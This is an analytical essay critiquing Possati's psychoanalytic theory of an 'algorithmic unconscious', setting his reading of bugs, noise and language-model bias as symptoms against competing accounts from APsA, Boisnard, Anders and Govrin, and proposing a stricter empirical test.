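### Two responses to the book

Marc Cheong, of the University of Melbourne, reviewed the 2021 book in *AI & Society*. His *Book review* (2024) draws on Latour and Ogden and cites Frederick Crews's hostile biography, *Freud: The Making of an Illusion* (2017), in which Crews argued that Freud had no sound evidence for his theories. If Crews was right, Possati's approach has a problem even before he applies any of those theories to a machine. In a note, Cheong considers the social context and the systems in which people use code and formulae, as well as the code and formulae themselves. This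 is fair to Possati, who uses "AI" to mean a field of interaction between people and machines.

The American Psychoanalytic Association (APsA) published a competing version of the idea in January 2026, *The Digital Looking-Glass*. The essay keeps the terms "algorithmic unconscious" and "container", but denies that AI "receives" projections as a subject might. People express hatred, envy and idealisation in the posts, news and books that developers use as training data, and the system reproduces those patterns. The essay recommends "digital mentalization", the habit of interpreting what AI produces through the human histories and decisions behind it.

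This account supplies a mechanism that Possati's data flow lacks, because envious sentences really are part of the data. But its container is much weaker than Bion's. The mother in Bion's theory makes her infant's distress bearable. APsA's system stores the hatred people put into it and returns it in a stronger form, which is roughly the opposite of what Bion described.

APsA distinguishes its version of the algorithmic unconscious from Possati's, which it describes as a "computational analogue to symbolic and affective processes" that risks treating machines as human. This summary is only half fair, because it leaves out his denial that machines have a hidden mind and his statement that emotion does not enter the code. But he also writes that a person's unconscious "continues to live in the machine", and that AI reproduces the organisation of the psyche. Taken literally, those sentences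 give good reason for the complaint. APsA's essay also cites Possati in its conclusion to support its view that the algorithmic unconscious reflects the residues of collective life, so the two positions look closer than its criticism suggests.

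## Reading errors and biases as symptoms

If people leave traces of themselves in machines, those traces should be detectable, and Possati looks for them in the machines' faults. Freud read slips of the tongue as signs of repression, and Possati proposes to read bugs, noise and biased output in the same way.

### What the term refers to

The meaning of "algorithmic unconscious" changes between the article and the book. In the 2020 article, Possati used the term for the hidden negotiations between human desire, logic and machinery, and equated it with the instability of AI. In the 2021 book, he defined the unconscious core of AI as "a set of projective identifications" and placed it beneath several other layers. From the top down, these are what a system is doing now, what it could equally have done, noise, and the social norms and habits it has absorbed from people.

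Under the 2020 definition, a program that runs out of memory would express the unconscious even if nobody had repressed anything, because a human wish has met a limit in the hardware. The 2021 definition is stricter, since a fault should trace back to a feeling or fantasy that somebody put into the machine.

To infer a feeling from a fault, Possati compares what a machine does with what it should do according to its designers' specification and its mathematical structure. The AI analyst looks behind the specification, much as a therapist listens for what a patient hides behind the ego. Possati says that the repressed material in AI violates the specification and "cannot be translated into computation", but these are different properties. A buggy program executes its faulty instructions exactly, so the bug violates the specification and is still fully computable.

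The link between wish and mistake is also clearer in Freud's slips. APsA's *Questioning Artificial Intelligence in Psychoanalysis* explains that a speaker choosing the next word draws on competing fields of association, and a word linked to an unconscious wish can intrude because it resembles the expected one. An analyst can then ask what the word brings to mind. A programmer could make the same kind of slip by, for example, typing a former partner's name instead of a similar command. But the unconscious wish would be the programmer's, and the code would only record the slip, as paper records a slip of the pen.

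### Programming errors

Possati borrows the logician Giuseppe Primiero's description of computer systems as having five levels: the designer's intention, the algorithm, the programming language, the machine code, and the electrical charge. An error occurs when one level fails to carry out the one above it. Designers may write requirements that contradict each other, choose an algorithm that doesn't solve the problem, or make a mistake in the code. At the lowest level, a component may break.

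Possati accepts this account but asks why the error arose. He traces it to a failed or pathological projective identification among the programmers and designers. He later limits this claim to "some, not all" errors, which is necessary because some errors have other causes, such as a worn-out chip.

Contradictory requirements are Possati's best candidate for an error that is also a symptom. Suppose two halves of a team want different things from a program but can't admit it, so they write both into the specification. An engineer would find the contradiction, and a psychoanalyst might explain why nobody had mentioned it. But customers who change their minds also produce contradictory requirements, and Possati doesn't trace any actual bug to a group's feelings.

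Possati also agrees with the French philosopher Stéphane Vial that software will always have bugs, because people can never fully control a program in advance. If so, bugs alone don't show that a particular team is troubled. Possati concedes that a single bug "is just a bug", but he hopes the pattern of all a system's bugs will reveal more.

### Noise

In engineering, noise is an unwanted disturbance in a signal, such as crackle on a telephone line. Possati compares information to the machine's ego and noise to its id, Freud's term for the drives. In his view, information moves a system forward, while noise repeats itself and pulls the system back to an earlier state, as regression does in a patient.

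Possati attributes the idea to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. According to Possati, noise for Shannon reduces entropy, meaning uncertainty about the message. But he opens his discussion with a passage from Shannon and Warren Weaver according to which noise increases uncertainty. He also equates noise with redundancy, which in Shannon's theory helps a receiver correct for noise. Readers can correct a misprint, for instance, because English spelling contains more letters than they need. The comparison with regression therefore has little support in Shannon.

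Possati counts unconscious projections, the machine's materials and its old specifications as its id. The old specifications are the most plausible. He quotes Weinberg's observation that choices from early in a program's life continue to affect it as it grows. Code that still runs after everybody has forgotten its purpose looks a little like a childhood habit that survives in an adult. But the purpose is usually forgotten because the code's author left and nobody wrote it down, which doesn't involve repression. Random noise from heat in a circuit is even less promising, since it doesn't depend on its builder's feelings.

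### The network that "slept"

The fourth case comes from a June 2020 news release by Los Alamos National Laboratory, which Possati quotes at length. Researchers there were training spiking neural networks, which imitate the way biological neurons fire, to classify objects without earlier examples for comparison. The networks became unstable after long periods of continuous learning. Almost as a last resort, the researchers fed in various kinds of noise. Gaussian noise, which covers a wide range of frequencies and amplitudes, worked best. The researchers suggested that it mimics what neurons receive during slow-wave sleep, and one of them, Yijing Watkins, compared it to a good night's rest.

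Her colleague Garrett Kenyon pointed out that the vast majority of machine-learning researchers never encounter this problem, because their more artificial systems can use mathematical operations across the whole network to control its activity. A network closer to biology lacks that control, and the noise appears to have compensated for this. Possati nevertheless heads his discussion "AI needs to sleep too", which generalizes to all AI from a problem with one unusual kind of network.

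Possati is also inconsistent about what the experiment establishes. He first says it is "too early to say" whether AI systems need an unconscious, then says the experiment "proves exactly" that information needs regressions to noise. At most, it showed that noise stabilised these networks. In his other cases the disturbance is the symptom, but here the engineers added noise on purpose to remove a disturbance. Possati doesn't identify any feeling the engineers had projected into the network.

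### Three explanations of a biased model

Bias is Possati's strongest case, because biased output often resembles human prejudice. His main example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He reports that many researchers had noticed that it was hard to make GPT-2 write about Muslims without mentioning violence or terrorism. He prints a few of its texts and adds that it treated Christians and Jews no better, but he gives no counts.

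Possati argues that harmful biases are failed projective identifications. The argument has some appeal because projection is a familiar explanation of prejudice, in which members of a majority deny their own aggression and see it in a minority. But the people who project in this way are those who wrote hostile texts about Muslims. Engineers who collect those texts to train a model need not share the writers' fears, or even have read the texts.

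Possati acknowledges the ordinary explanations for errors and bias, which he lists as poor or incomplete training data, the design of the algorithm, misleading correlations and the narrow social background of many engineers. He also discusses software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it rated Black people as higher risk than white people. Possati comments that the software "does nothing more than reflect" an existing prejudice in the American system. Here he is explaining the bias by the data, which leaves little of it for the software's makers to have projected.

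The explanations make different predictions about a link such as the one between Muslims and violence.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Different teams get the link from the same texts, and it weakens if they use less hostile texts | The link is just as strong after the texts change |
| Design choices | With the same texts, the link varies with how a team filters them and trains the model | Changes in filtering and training make no difference |
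| Makers' unconscious | Teams with different unconscious fears make different choices, and their models differ to match | Analysis of the teams doesn't predict how their models differ |

The third explanation depends on the other two, since a fear can reach a model only through somebody's choice of data or design. Possati therefore has to explain why a team made the choices it did. Suppose a team heard repeated complaints about anti-Muslim output, had an easy way to reduce it and kept finding poor reasons to delay. A psychoanalyst might then help explain the delay.

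The book comes closest to evidence of repression in the testimony of Yaël Eisenstat, who spent six months working on election integrity at Facebook. She knew nobody there who wanted to build bias into their work or who knew how to counter it methodically. This supports the claim that bias can be unintended, but it doesn't show repression, because people who have never learned to deal with a problem haven't pushed it out of their minds.

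### Whether models resemble their makers

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tested whether models from different parts of the world express different political views. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. The same model then read each description in a fresh conversation and judged, on a five-point scale, what the writer probably thought of the person.

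The differences were clearest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But the same model also gave different assessments in different languages, which its makers' psychology alone cannot explain, since the makers were the same. Differences between the texts available in each language are a more likely cause, although a model may also rate tone differently across languages.

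The regional differences are harder to interpret because companies in different countries may use different texts, obey different laws and pursue different aims. Teuken, a German model that its developers explicitly designed to reflect European values, was a clear outlier when it answered in French and Spanish, which suggests that deliberate aims can have an effect. Buyl and colleagues write that design choices may embed an ideology "intentionally or inadvertently", but they did not study the developers' minds. Possati could cite their results as evidence that machines resemble their makers, though only for models from 2024 or earlier, but the results do not show that repression produced the resemblance.

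### Boisnard's rival account

Philippe Boisnard (2026), of the University of Paris 8, keeps Possati's term but removes the makers' psychology from it. In an article also called *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, he argues that some biases arise from the technical mechanism itself, regardless of what anyone intended or felt. He cites Tarek Naous and Wei Xu, who found in 2025 that language models represent concepts related to Islam, but not comparable concepts from other cultures, as close to violence or terrorism. Possati had earlier seen the same problem in GPT-2. Boisnard attributes it to how models encode and associate words rather than to a designer's fear.

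For his own measurements, Boisnard translated ten short sentences, such as a request to explain Ramadan, and counted the tokens each system needed. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and each may be a whole word or part of one.

| Model | Average tokens in English | Average tokens in Modern Standard Arabic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 1.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.4 | 31.8 | 2.07 |
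| Mistral 7B | 8.4 | 33.1 | 3.94 |

Companies commonly charge by the token, and a model can handle only a limited number at once, so Arabic speakers may pay more and fit less text into a conversation. Boisnard argues that the fragmentation also makes the model worse at understanding Arabic. He describes a related problem with Darija, the Arabic spoken in Morocco. Models learn most from frequent patterns, so they tend to treat Darija as faulty standard Arabic and "correct" it.

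Ten sentences are too few to give reliable averages for a whole language, but the counts show that the systems treated these sentences unequally. They also support an explanation that doesn't involve projection, because a program that builds its vocabulary from mostly English text will split Arabic into smaller pieces regardless of how its developers feel about Arabic. This mechanism also depends on the data, since a more balanced collection of text would produce a different vocabulary. But it cannot explain Possati's main example, in which a model links Muslims with violence in English, because there are no Arabic words to split. The training texts remain the better explanation for that example.

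### Whether an algorithm could have an unconscious

Boisnard says his mechanisms are literally an unconscious, so he has to answer an objection that Eric Anders made to Possati in 2025. As Boisnard summarises it, Anders argues that the Lacanian unconscious is indeterminate because it always contains more meaning than any formal system can capture. An algorithm, by contrast, is a definite procedure whose steps a person could in principle follow, so Anders concludes that it cannot have an unconscious. The fact that language models often choose words partly at random doesn't answer this objection, because random choice doesn't supply the extra meaning Anders describes.

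The objection mainly damages Possati's more literal statements, such as his claim that AI reproduces the organisation of the psyche.

Boisnard concedes that algorithms have no desires and repress nothing in Freud's sense. He replies that "unconscious" can also describe a structure, provided that it meets three conditions:

- It produces effects without anybody thinking or intending them.
- The system cannot examine it.
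- It reveals itself through symptoms.

Boisnard argues that language models meet all three conditions because the division of text into tokens affects every answer, the model cannot inspect it, and poor handling of Darija is a visible result. But a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy also meets them, since nobody intended the error, the scale cannot detect it, and it appears in every reading. His definition avoids Anders's objection by making "unconscious" mean little more than a hidden cause. The audits he recommends, such as counting tokens by language and checking whether moderation systems wrongly block dialects, would be just as useful without calling that cause unconscious.

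Aner Govrin (2025), of Bar-Ilan University, reaches a conclusion similar to Anders's by a different route. In *Beyond the black box*, he relies on the psychoanalyst Ignacio Matte-Blanco, who tried in 1959 to state the logic of the unconscious formally. In ordinary logic, if John is Peter's father, Peter is John's son. Matte-Blanco held that the unconscious treats every relation as identical to its converse, as if Peter were also John's father.

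This rule would explain several features that Freud found in dreams. If "before" is the same as "after", events have no order in time. If a part can contain the whole that contains it, one image can stand for many things. Govrin argues that algorithms cannot work like this, because they follow classical logic, carry out steps in order and cannot accept a contradiction.

The argument confuses the rules a computer runs on with the rules it can represent. A programmer could write a short program that adds "Peter is John's father" whenever it reads "John is Peter's father", and the computer would still follow classical logic while running it. The program would not have an unconscious, but the reason would have to be something other than logic, such as its lack of a body or wishes, which Govrin also mentions. He acknowledges that critics have questioned the evidence for Matte-Blanco's theory and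 found paradoxes in it.

Govrin does not use the argument against Possati. He thinks that human unconscious processes shape algorithms, even though algorithms cannot reproduce those processes. He suggests, for example, that a developer with unresolved anxieties about control might write an overzealous security program. The example clearly illustrates what Possati has in mind, but it is hypothetical.

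### The study Possati proposes

To find real examples, Possati suggests that researchers collect all the bugs and errors a system produces while a psychoanalyst works with the group that designed it. He expects that particular types of bug will "most likely" go with particular psychological, social and cultural dynamics.

The book's conclusion expands this into a three-part programme. The analyst first observes programmers at their daily work, then holds psychoanalytic sessions with them, and finally studies mixed groups of people and AI systems. The analyst also reads the software and relates it to what happened in the sessions. Possati leaves open whether the analyst should give the resulting interpretations to the people, the machines or both. He presents the programme as a kind of therapy, and his publisher likewise describes the analysis of programmers and faults as a tool for a healthy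 relationship between humans and AI.

Possati did not carry out this plan in his later study of Replika. APsA's *Refractions in the Digital Mirror* announces a book that will apply projective identification to AI bias, and asserts that developers have "unconsciously embedded their biases" in machines. That assertion is close to Possati's hypothesis, but it is not based on a comparison of developers' psychoanalyses with their bugs.

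The study Possati describes would support his hypothesis too easily. An analyst who knows both the group and its bugs can nearly always find a resemblance between them. A team that quarrels may write modules that don't work together, but poor communication would explain this without any unconscious process. His hypothesis also includes social and cultural dynamics, so even a finding that tired teams make more mistakes might seem to confirm it.

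A stricter version would collect the two kinds of evidence separately. Analysts would study several teams working on similar programs and write down which faults they expected from each before seeing any code. Engineers who knew nothing about the sessions would classify the bugs. The researchers would then check whether the analysts' predictions were more accurate than chance and than predictions based on ordinary facts such as deadlines, experience and program size.

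If the analysts did no better than those ordinary facts across a reasonable number of teams, the result would count against Possati. He could still say that the relevant projections had stayed hidden, or that these bugs were among the errors with no unconscious cause, so he would need to state beforehand which errors his theory covers. If the analysts did clearly better, he would have evidence that a group's emotional life affects its software. He would still have to show that the emotions involved were repressed, because a team's open resentments could also affect the code.
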